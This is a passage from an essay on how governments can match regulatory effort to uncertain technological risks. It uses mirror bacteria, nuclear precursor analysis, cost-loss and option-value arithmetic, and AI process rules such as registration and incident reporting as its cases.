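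The danger was also distant. Adamala and colleagues judged the capability was probably at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Hunt (2024), in *Scientists warn of 'unprecedented' risks of research into mirror life*, reports that succeeding within a decade would require a coordinated effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. One of the 38, the plant scientist Jonathan Jones, told CNN that "the risk of something bad happening is low", but that the consequences would be awful.

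Adamala and colleagues recommended that, unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, nobody should be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and funders should not pay for it. This reverses the burden of proof for one kind of organism. They also proposed preventing the production of a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and asked governments to consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. But they wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules used as drugs, and they encouraged research into detection and immunity that does not require making the bacteria.

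The proposal meets Gardiner's conditions fairly well. Probabilities are unavailable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the benefits of the organism itself appear small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it. Sunstein's objection is weak against a ban that gives up so little, but it becomes stronger as the ban extends to the earlier steps.

### Researchers who object

Zhu (2025) made that objection in *Nature*. He is a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. He expects it to speed up drug discovery greatly. Dozens of mirror molecules are already in development as drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Zhu agrees that prohibiting the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he worries that fear of an organism that is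 still a distant prospect will stop useful research on molecules. He argues that if a possibility this remote justified a moratorium on basic research, the same reasoning would justify restrictions across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

His own work shows how far off the organism is. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and the simplified mirror ribosome it started on in 2016 was still years from finished. He therefore proposes that governments consider restrictions once someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He believes they would still have time to act then, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make.

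Zhu's proposed trigger needs a precise definition. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times writers do not count it as alive. Whether it passes Zhu's checkpoint depends on how many generations of division count as self-replication. The same writers note that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium. If he is right, the interval Zhu relies on may also shrink.

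Other critics doubt that the organism would be so dangerous. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* cites Ratmir Derda, a chemical biologist at the University of Alberta, who points out that the human body has evolved to detect mirror-image sugars. Some natural bacteria also have capsules made of right-handed amino acids. According to *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, a vaccine based on the anthrax bacterium's capsule produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacterium. Mammals would therefore have some defence against mirror bacteria, though probably without the help of T cells, which many of the body's strongest immune responses depend on.

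Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* describes modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells in the wild. This weakens the ecological part of the warning more than the medical part. *Microbial Primer* describes an animal whose immune system fails to clear the invader as a temperate environment with enough usable nutrients, so a microbe that does poorly in soil might still do well there. The objections make the worst case less likely but not implausible, and none of them shows that anyone needs a mirror bacterium.

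### How much effort the warning obtained

Scientists responded first. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. They had met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated limits on recombinant DNA fifty years earlier. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies began a study.

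Public bodies' responses varied in strength. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning.

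The firmest measure came in July 2026, nineteen months after the warning. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and counts creating mirror organisms as such research. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy still allows purely computational design in most cases.

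The warning was only partly responsible for the policy, which carries out an executive order on gain-of-function research in general and mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes. But without the warning, the drafters would probably not have thought of an organism that nobody can yet make. Naming it also avoided a problem with the policy's plausibility test. For other experiments, the policy treats an outcome as a potential one if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A reviewer who applied this test strictly might therefore approve an experiment with a very small chance of catastrophe, even though the narrow principle exists largely for such cases.

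A mostly theoretical signal led to a ban on funding for mirror bacteria, near the top of the range of governance effort, at least several years before the danger could arise. The ban disrupted little, however, because no company was selling mirror bacteria, few scientists were trying to make them, and those who gave up the goal could continue working on mirror molecules. A similar warning about a profitable technology would probably have met far more resistance.

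The Straits Times writers report no consensus on how early on the path to a mirror bacterium to draw a red line, because the technologies that could lead to one also produce medical benefits. Five scholars, two of whom had signed the original warning, have proposed points at which researchers would stop and deliberate before going further. A reply in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that this approach suits legitimate researchers but neglects people who want to cause a catastrophe.

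It also matters whose judgement of plausibility counts. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, notes that ordinary public funders in the United States, China and Europe paid for the early research. More recent campaigning about the risk has had links to philanthropies concerned with human extinction. Those links don't make the warning wrong, and Zhu has declared competing interests too. But all this is a reason for governments to have the claims checked by scientists with no stake in either side.

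There is no binding worldwide prohibition yet. Even in the United States, the funding ban does not cover companies that take no federal money, and the policy's drafters acknowledge that Congress would have to pass further legislation to stop all such work.

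## The case for matching effort to expected loss

The funding ban on mirror bacteria was easy to justify partly because it cost so little. People who reason from expected loss, as insurers and many economists do, would apply the same thinking to every measure. The less a measure costs and the greater the harm it would prevent, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it. They therefore use each measure's cost and the losses it would prevent to calculate how probable the danger must be, rather than setting one standard of proof for all measures.

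### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the technology turns out to be dangerous. If the technology is dangerous, the measure averts a loss of A. When the probability of danger is p, the expected saving is p × A, so the measure is worth taking if

p × A > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ A

Meteorologists worked out this rule in the 1950s for people who have to act on uncertain forecasts, such as a fruit grower deciding whether to heat an orchard against frost.

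Suppose a licensing scheme costs 1 unit and would avert half of a loss of 40, or 20. The scheme is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. At the 2% from the opening example, the expected saving is only 0.4, so the scheme is not worthwhile. The laboratory precursor is a weak signal, but it raises the probability to 9.3% and the expected saving to about 1.85, nearly twice the scheme's cost. The scheme is then worthwhile, even though the agency will probably spend the money without averting any loss.

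The bar also determines how strong a signal has to be. Raising the probability from 2% to 5% takes a signal with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. If the loss were 10 instead of 40, the bar would be 20% and the ratio would have to exceed 12. If the loss were 400, the bar would be 0.5%, which is already below the initial 2%, so the agency should license the technology before it receives any warning.

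An agency usually has several measures to choose from. The table shows the expected saving minus the cost for three alternatives, using invented costs and effects and a loss of 40. The probabilities come from the opening example and apply before any signal, after one precursor, after two independent precursors, and after measured harm.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if dangerous | 2% | 9.3% | 34% | 80% |
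|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | 0.05 | 4 | +0.03 | +0.32 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Licensing | 1 | 20 | −0.6 | +0.85 | +5.8 | +15 |
| Ban | 10 | 38 | −9.2 | −6.5 | +2.8 | +20.4 |

At a 34% probability of harm, a ban is better than doing nothing, but licensing is better still, so the agency should compare each measure with the next cheaper one. A ban costs 9 more than licensing and would avert 18 more in losses if the harm occurred, so it is worth choosing over licensing only when the probability is above 50%. Bommasani and his colleagues wanted stronger evidence for measures that commit a government to more, and this calculation leads to the same conclusion. But a duty to report is already worth having at 2%, before anyone has shown any harm.

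The rule treats a loss of 40 as 40 times as bad as a loss of 1. A government may reasonably think that a very large loss is worse than that. If it counts the 40 as 80, the bar for licensing falls from 5% to 2.5%. Taleb's argument about ruin is the extreme case. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, the bar falls to zero for any measure that might help, and the rule can no longer rank those measures.

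### How sensitive a warning system should be

The agency can also decide how much evidence should set off an alarm. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues modelled this choice in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), for systems that can change abruptly once they pass a tipping point. University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions?* illustrates the model with a fish population. A scientific agency observes the fish and calculates an indicator that rises as the tipping point approaches. If the indicator exceeds a trigger value, decision-makers receive a yes-or-no warning and can adjust what they do.

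*Early warning systems*, a companion paper by Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025), finds that the best design and the value of such a system depend on the size of the possible damage and the decision-maker's attitude to risk. The 1,000 technologies from the opening example illustrate the effect of damage size. The agency licenses every technology it flags, at a cost of 1 each, and the table gives the total saving minus the total cost.

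| Bar for action | Dangers caught | False alarms | Licensing averts 10 | Licensing averts 20 | Licensing averts 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 294 | −150 | +10 | +2,890 |
| Middle | 10 | 98 | −8 | +92 | +1,892 |
| High | 4 | 1 | +35 | +75 | +795 |

Each bar is best for one size of loss, so nobody can say whether 294 false alarms are too many without knowing how much loss the misses would cause. In the middle column of savings, looking for the precursor gains 92 units over 1,000 technologies, so the agency should pay up to 0.092 units per technology for the test, about a tenth of what licensing costs. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* applies similar reasoning to disaster relief, where an organisation has to choose which forecasts, by magnitude, probability and lead time, should release aid before a disaster. It recommends working out the value of a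 forecast together with the people who will act on it.

In Diekert and Heyen's model, a warning system can also increase the chance of crossing the tipping point. When no warning comes, decision-makers reasonably conclude that the tipping point is further away, and they may then take more risk than they would have without the system. In the agency's case, a technology without the precursor still has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, which is lower than 2% but would be a mistake to treat as zero.

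People don't seem to weigh false alarms against misses well without help. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured what people would pay for warnings of differing quality. The price fell too little as false alarms became more costly when the danger was improbable, and too little as misses became more costly when it was probable. The results fit a rule of thumb that treats both errors alike. Following that rule would be expensive for the agency, because 980 of its 1,000 technologies are harmless. Each extra percentage point of false alarms means about ten needless licensing schemes, which cost about 10 in total, while an extra percentage point of misses means 0.2 more missed dangers, which cost about 4.

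### Dividing effort among technologies

The agency with forty staff has to choose between technologies as well as between measures. If one more person would avert more expected loss working on viruses than on reactors, the agency should move someone from reactors to viruses. It should keep moving people until the last person on each technology averts the same expected loss.

The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose x staff avert a share of the possible loss equal to

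1 − exp(−kx)

With k = 0.1, ten staff avert 63% of the loss, twenty avert 86% and thirty avert 95%. If the technology has a probability p of causing a loss L, the last person averts an expected loss of p × L × k × exp(−kx). Setting this equal to a common value v for every technology and solving for x gives

x = ln(pLk ÷ v) ÷ k

Because the probability is inside a logarithm, multiplying it by five adds ln 5 ÷ k to the effort, or about 16 staff when k = 0.1, whether the technology had ten staff before or thirty. A technology that becomes five times as likely to be dangerous therefore deserves more effort, but usually not five times as much, because the first few people have already done the most useful work.

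This holds v fixed, so the agency can hire until another person is no longer worth the cost. If it is limited to forty staff, it has to move people from other teams instead. Suppose each of the four technologies starts with ten staff and a 2% probability of a loss of 40, and a warning then raises the probability for the viruses to 10%. The virus team should still end up 16 people larger than each of the others, with about 22 staff to their 6. The last person on every team now averts more loss than before, which is an argument for a larger budget. A fifth technology with the same possible loss would get nobody unless its probability exceeded about 1.1%.

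The logarithm follows from one plausible assumption about returns, and an agency should check whether its own work fits it. If every doubling of staff averted the same additional loss, effort would be proportional to probability, and a fivefold rise in probability would justify five times the staff. Some work, such as building a laboratory that can test for a hazard, is nearly useless until it is complete, so a small agency may do better to finish one project than to start four.

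Few bodies can move effort between technologies, because each technology has its own regulator and budget. Baum (2013), in *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, argued for a single regime after noticing at a risk conference that talks about synthetic biology and nanotechnology raised much the same issues. One body could forecast for every technology and set one standard for laboratory transparency and one policy for whistleblowers. It could also compare the risks of a virus with those of a reactor, although Baum does not discuss how it should divide its budget. But a single body would have a single set of blind spots, and separate regulators know their own industries better.

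Many governments and advisers use a coarser method that needs no probabilities. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by an international group of experts, sorts AI risks by urgency and by potential consequences. A risk is urgent if harm is already occurring, spreads quickly or leaves little time to intervene. Its consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. This gives four responses:

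| | Local, correctable consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| More urgent | Rapid response to contain the harm | Assessment before release, with means to intervene afterwards |

The scheme deliberately has no numerical thresholds, so officials can't use it to work out how many staff each box should have. Two risks in the same box get the same response even if one is a hundred times as probable, and the cost of the response does not affect which box a risk goes in. The scheme does account for time, which the simple cost-loss rule leaves out. An economist can add time to that rule by counting only the loss that a measure would avert if it took effect when it realistically could.

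### How the nuclear regulator turns near misses into effort

An agency that wants to match effort to probability needs a steady supply of information about near misses. For AI, this is often missing. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference group assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has had a programme for this since 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim from the start was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants. In 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, an expert committee had recommended studying accident precursors.

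NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps. Plant owners must report certain events, such as the failure of a safety system. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory review 100 to 200 of these reports in full each year and discard about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts enter the faults that occurred into a computer model of the plant. If an event such as a loss of outside power started an accident sequence, they calculate the probability of reactor core damage given that event. If equipment was only broken or worn, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

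A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. A plant loses outside power once in 30 years on average. It then needs one of two diesel generators, each of which fails one time in 50, and if both fail the operators still save the core nine times in ten. One generator is broken for a month. The chance of losing power in that month is 1 in 360, so the chance of core damage is

1/360 × 1/50 × 1/10 ≈ 5.6 in a million

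With both generators working, the risk would have been about 0.1 in a million. The broken generator therefore added about 5.4 in a million, even though the power never went out.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor, which it reports to Congress, at one in 1,000. Analysts also look for faults that overlapped, because two faults that are minor separately can be serious together. If the second generator in the example had been out of service for maintenance during the same month, the probability would have been fifty times higher.

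A related process grades each failing by a plant owner with a colour. A table called the Action Matrix then links the colours to inspection effort. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* lists the consequences, and the table here shows the usual result of a single finding.

| Colour | Added probability of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Ordinary inspections; the owner corrects the fault |
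| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The owner analyses the cause and inspectors review the analysis |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors also assess for themselves how far the problem extends |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more | A broad inspection that includes safety culture, written commitments from the owner, and possibly an order to shut down |

Lesser findings add up, so three White findings in the same area of safety bring the same response as one Yellow finding. The column beyond Red is for unacceptable performance, and the NRC does not let a plant in that column operate.

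Each colour covers a tenfold range of probability, and a finding one colour worse generally moves the plant one column along. This resembles the logarithmic result above, in which equal multiples of probability add equal amounts of effort, though the matrix's steps are not equal in staff hours. The colours depend on probability alone. This is a reasonable shortcut for reactors, because a damaged core is a similar kind of loss at every plant, but an agency comparing reactors with viruses could not use it. If core damage cost $10 billion, the expected loss would be $10,000 at the bottom of the White band and $1 million at the bottom of the Red band.

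### Davis-Besse

The most serious precursor of this century was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in February 2002. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) reports that the owner inspected the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel and found three leaking through cracks. During the repairs, one tube came loose and the owner found damage to the vessel's lid. The analysts combined this damage and the cracks with two other faults, a sump that debris might have clogged and emergency pumps that might have failed. Together, the faults had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery (NRC, 2004), sixty times the threshold for a Red finding. The NRC's list, which runs to 2024, has no later significant precursor.

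A number of this kind can be very useful, but the NRC issued its preliminary analysis two and a half years after the discovery. The most important decision came in late 2001, when the NRC let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the risk estimate behind that decision was flawed and too low. The NRC (2004) disputed parts of this, including the GAO's statement that the NRC's estimate had exceeded the level of risk it normally accepts. It also pointed to an investigation into whether the plant's owner had given it complete and accurate information.

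The GAO auditors also found that the NRC had carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it regarded the plant's owner as a good performer. Its low estimate of danger reduced the effort that could have shown the estimate to be wrong. This can happen in any system that matches effort to estimated risk. The best protection is a minimum level of inspection for every plant, however safe it seems, and the Action Matrix includes one.

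The NRC is reconsidering how large that minimum should be. In March 2026 the commission voted for changes that would cut these baseline inspections by 38% when combined with changes from 2025 and others still at the proposal stage. American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* gives the annual hours as 1,245, down from 2,018. According to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), performance has improved since 2000, and some inspections take a lot of work but find very little. Expected-loss reasoning supports a cut if the risk has fallen. But fewer inspections will also produce fewer findings, so a low number of findings after 2026 will be weaker evidence of safety than it was before. The commissioners have told their staff to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028.

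### Noisy estimates

Anyone who ranks risks by estimated loss will tend to overestimate the one at the top. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose four technologies each have a true expected loss of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 5 or 15. Each estimate is right on average, but the chance that at least one is 15 is 15 in 16, so the highest estimate averages about 14.4. An agency that puts its effort into whichever technology ranks first will usually find the danger smaller than it expected.

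The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the agency would have expected before it made the estimate. Noisier estimates shrink more. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, then

new estimate = prior + w × (raw estimate − prior)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Say past technologies had an average expected loss of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. A well-studied pesticide has a raw estimate of 18 with an error of 3, so w is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5, and the new estimate is 14. A speculative technology has a raw estimate of 25 with an error of 6. Here w is 9 ÷ 45, or 0.2, and the new estimate is 13. The pesticide now ranks first.

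The agency's 9.3% already includes a correction of this kind. A precursor with a likelihood ratio of 5 would give an 83% probability of danger if danger and safety had been equally likely beforehand, but the 2% starting estimate lowers this to 9.3%. Diminishing returns also limit the effect of overestimating an expected loss. With k = 0.1, a 44% overestimate adds fewer than four people when the agency holds the value of the last person fixed.

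Shrinking harm estimates toward the average for past technologies works poorly for the cases that worry supporters of precaution. If most past technologies did moderate harm, a bell curve around their average gives catastrophe almost no probability, and no theoretical argument will change the estimate much. A prior that allows for rare extreme losses avoids this problem, but past technologies provide very little evidence about how rare such losses are.

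### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described another difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a chance he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet a good bet.

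A warning can have the same effect on a budget. Suppose someone tells the agency that a fifth technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 40 billion units. The expected loss is 40,000, compared with 0.8 for each of the other technologies at 2%. Even with diminishing returns, the fortieth person on the fifth technology would avert about 900 times as much as the first person on any other. All forty staff should therefore move to it, based on a figure that nobody can check.

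Ignoring every probability below a simple floor is a poor answer. The NRC pays attention to one-in-a-million increases and has good reasons to. People can also get under a floor by dividing a danger with a probability of 1 in 100,000 into a hundred scenarios of 1 in 10 million each. An official who considers the scenarios separately would dismiss them all.

Asking what evidence supports the number is more convincing. The NRC gets its small probabilities by multiplying failure rates of pumps and generators along a sequence that engineers can inspect. The mugger offers no evidence for his probability, and adds none when he raises the reward. If Pascal halves the probability each time the mugger doubles the reward, the expected gain never grows. An agency can likewise give little credit to a larger claimed loss unless the argument for it has improved too. It might also limit the share of its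 budget that goes to dangers with only speculative support. This limit departs from matching effort to expected loss, but it can be defended on practical grounds, because without it the agency's work would depend on whoever made the largest claim.

This objection is weaker against many of the warnings that governments actually receive. A 2% or 9.3% chance of danger is not tiny, so an official cannot dismiss it as a Pascal's mugging just because the possible loss is very large.

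### Probabilities that may be arbitrary

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgements applies directly to the cost-loss rule, because the rule needs a probability. Its supporters can reply that a rough one is often enough. The agency can calculate the bar first and then ask whether the probability is above it. Suppose experts put the danger anywhere between 2% and 20%. In the example above, the duty to report has a bar of 1.25%, so it is worth having on every expert's estimate. A ban is better than licensing only if the probability is above 50%, so it is not justified on any expert's estimate. The estimates fall on both sides of the 5% bar for licensing, so more research would be most useful there.

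The reply works less well for dividing staff among technologies. If k = 0.1 and the value of the last person stays fixed, a tenfold disagreement about one probability changes the ideal effort by 23 people, and the agency has only 40. Costs and effects can be as uncertain as the probability. Nobody knew in advance how much restricting encryption would have cost online commerce. If the cost of licensing might be anything from 0.2 to 5, the probability needed to justify it might be anything from 1% to 25%.

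For a new technology, experts may differ by far more than that. If some put the danger at 0.01% and others at 10%, they will disagree even about the duty to report. Applying the rule then shows what they disagree about but does not settle it, so the agency needs a way to choose that does not depend on the probability.

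## The case for small, reversible steps that bring in information

Even when experts' estimates of a danger's probability range from 0.01% to 10%, an agency can judge how easily it could undo a measure and what it would learn in the meantime. Those who follow Collingridge choose measures mainly on these grounds. They would begin with cheap steps that are easy to reverse and commit to expensive ones only as they learn more.

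### Matching the response to what is known

Igor Ansoff, a scholar of business strategy, proposed a rule of this kind for companies in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). The Arab oil embargo had recently caught many firms unprepared. Most of these firms had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which people had blamed for earlier surprises. Ansoff argued that planners waited for information precise enough to plan with, and by then they had little time left.

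Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, describe Ansoff's five levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, a manager senses only that there is a threat or an opportunity. She then learns its source, then roughly what its effects will be, including their size and timing, and then which responses are possible. At the highest level, she can predict the outcome. Ansoff called a signal weak if she could learn no more from it than the source of the threat or opportunity.

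He proposes firmer responses as knowledge grows. A firm that only senses trouble with its oil supply can improve its awareness by following events more closely and working out how much oil each factory uses. It can also become more flexible, for instance by fitting boilers that burn either oil or coal. It should commit to one course, such as closing its oil-fired plants, only when it knows enough to compare the alternatives. The agency with forty staff could first read about altered viruses, then train inspectors who can work on either viruses or chemicals, and license laboratories only later.

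Holopainen and Toivonen argue in *Weak signals* that Ansoff's concept originally lacked an accurate definition. The concept also concerns how much is known about a threat, which is different from a likelihood ratio. Six unexplained deaths in one factory may make danger almost certain even though nobody knows the cause. Ansoff would call that signal weak, although its likelihood ratio is high. The warning about mirror bacteria, by contrast, describes the source, the mechanism and possible countermeasures in detail but leaves much doubt about whether the disaster would happen. An agency deciding whether to act needs the odds of disaster, but it also needs such details to choose what to do.

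According to Mankelwicz and Kitahara, Ansoff thought managers often notice weak signals but search for more information too little and too late. They add that many decision-makers give too much weight to the newest data or to early conclusions, which can end the search too soon.

### The value of waiting to learn

A year earlier, economists had worked out how to calculate option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that nobody could restore after developing it. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam if it later learns that the wilderness is worth little, but after building the dam it can't get the wilderness back, however valuable that turns out to be. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility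 effect.

Suppose a new technology has a probability p of being dangerous. If it is harmless, it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, permitting it causes a loss of 100 that no later decision can undo. The agency can permit the technology at once or hold it back for one period, during which research will reveal which kind it is. The average results are

permit at once: 20 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 20 − 120p

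hold for one period: 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 10p

Holding is better if p is above about 9.1%. If no research were coming, the agency could only permit the technology or refuse it permanently, and refusal would be better only if p were above 16.7%. The prospect of learning more therefore lowers the probability at which caution is the better choice. After the laboratory precursor in the opening example, p is 9.3%, so holding is slightly better, at 9.07 against 8.89.

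Arrow and Fisher's option value is the difference between the value of holding with the prospect of learning and the value of holding without it. At 9.3%, holding without learning is worth nothing, because the agency would do best to refuse the technology in the second period too, so the option value is the full 9.07. But the research adds only 0.18, because the agency could have had 8.89 by permitting the technology at once. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision, and an agency that confuses the two could pay far too much for research.

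The calculation uses plain averages, so the result does not depend on any dislike of risk. It does require uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn to occur together. Suppose the agency could withdraw a dangerous technology after the first period with a loss of only 10. Permitting it and watching would then be worth 20 − 30p, and holding would be better only if p were above 50%. If the harm is irreversible but the research has only an even chance of giving an answer, the threshold for holding rises from 9.1% to 13%.

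How the information arrives matters too. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Wildavsky thought people learn what is safe mainly by using things. If he is right about a technology, an agency that holds it back will learn little by waiting.

A small trial can help in that case. Suppose the agency permits a tenth of normal use in the first period, and full use in the second if nothing goes wrong. If a tenth of the use does a tenth of the harm, the trial is worth 11 − 21p, which is better than full permission when p is above 9.1% and better than refusal when p is below 52%. Harm is reasonably assumed to scale with use for many medicines and pesticides, but not for something that spreads by itself. A single escaped mirror bacterium might do as much harm as a thousand. The trial would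 then be worse than full permission at every probability, because it would carry the full risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit.

### Permission under a process rule

The agency could also permit the technology under a process rule that requires developers to test it, monitor it and report problems. Suppose the rule costs 1 and prevents 80% of the loss, because someone notices the danger early and stops the technology from being used. The table compares this option with the others, using the probabilities from the opening example.

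| Choice | If harmless | If dangerous | Average | At 2% | At 9.3% | At 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit at once | 20 | −100 | 20 − 120p | 17.6 | 8.9 | −20.5 |
| Permit under a process rule | 19 | −21 | 19 − 40p | 18.2 | 15.3 | 5.5 |
| Hold for one period | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p | 9.8 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The process rule is the best choice whenever p is between 1.25% and 30%. This range is wide enough that many people who disagree about the probability would still choose the same rule. An expert who puts p at 0.01% thinks the rule is a mistake, but she expects to lose only about 1 by accepting it. An expert who puts p at 10% thinks the rule is worth 6 more than the next-best option.

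The result depends heavily on the assumed 80%. If the harm appears long after the exposure, or all at once, monitoring may avert very little of it.

| Share of the loss that the rule averts | Probabilities at which the rule is best |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% to 30% |
| 50% | 2% to 15% |
| 20% | 5% to 10% |
| 11% or less | None |

The size of the loss also matters, because the process rule leaves a fifth of it in place. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, holding the technology back would become better than the process rule at a 4.3% probability of harm. If the loss were 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.45%. So for a catastrophe, the reasoning that usually favours cautious permission supports holding the technology back, as does the narrow version of the precautionary principle.

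An agency that won't estimate a probability can compare regrets, meaning how far each choice could fall short of what would have been best in hindsight. The largest possible regret is 100 for permission, 21 for the process rule, 20 for refusal and 10 for holding. To minimize the largest regret, the agency would therefore hold back every new technology. But holding does worse on average than the process rule if most technologies are harmless. At a 2% probability of harm, it is worth 8.4 less.

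### What process rules look like

Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, such as requiring a nutrition label on food, from restrictions, such as banning an ingredient. They list fifteen objectives for AI policy, all meant to produce evidence without assuming that any particular risk is real. Some are institutions or duties that would give a government information it can't easily get now.

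| Measure | What the government could learn |
|---|---|
| Registration of advanced systems, including those that a company uses only internally | Which systems exist |
| Reports on computing power and where it is | Who has the means to build larger systems |
| Risk assessment by an independent party | Whether the developer's own tests missed anything |
| Monitoring after release | How people use the system, and with what effects |
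| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong |
| Protection for whistleblowers | What official reports omit |

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions: Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five had an institute for AI governance, and three required developers to register systems. Only the European Union had enacted a duty to report incidents. None had adopted a proposal to let courts compare competing developers' safety documents, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the most careful one. The comparison is now dated. For example, California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026.

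Process rules can tolerate a crude definition of whom they cover. Many proposals apply only to AI systems whose training used more than a certain amount of money or computing power, although neither measures danger well. Casper and colleagues accept that a restriction based on such a threshold would need careful analysis of costs and benefits. But if a registration rule covers too many companies, the only harm is that some fill in an unnecessary form. That argument holds for false alarms, but a crude threshold can also cause misses, because the government gets no information about a dangerous system that falls below it.

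The measures still burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome ones, such as assessing risks and releasing systems in stages. This reply is weaker for a small company that has made no such promises, because it would have to start from nothing.

The more serious doubt is whether these rules would prevent much harm. A register of AI systems prevents none by itself. In the example, the process rule prevents 80% of the loss only because someone reads the reports, recognises the danger and has the power to stop the use. Most of the fifteen objectives concern what developers write down, and even the shutdown objective only requires them to record whether they have a shutdown procedure. A government that adopted all fifteen would know much more, but it would need further powers to act on that knowledge.

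### Choosing what to watch

Monitoring everything is too expensive, so an agency has to decide which developments would be informative. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) offer a method for doing this for AI. The organisers first choose an event that worries them and ask experts which milestones lie on the way to it. The experts then draw a map with arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. Finally, they look for milestones that many others depend on, or that lie on the only route to an important one. These milestones, called canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air, deserve the closest monitoring.

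Cremer and Whittlestone use voter manipulation as one example. They would start by interviewing people who run online influence campaigns, who know what limits them. The interviews might show that voters stop talking to automated accounts once they realise no human is writing. Specialists in machine learning, linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the language skills that a more convincing program would need, and vote where they could not agree. Progress on one of those skills, such as recognising the emotion in a message, might be the canary, or early-warning sign.

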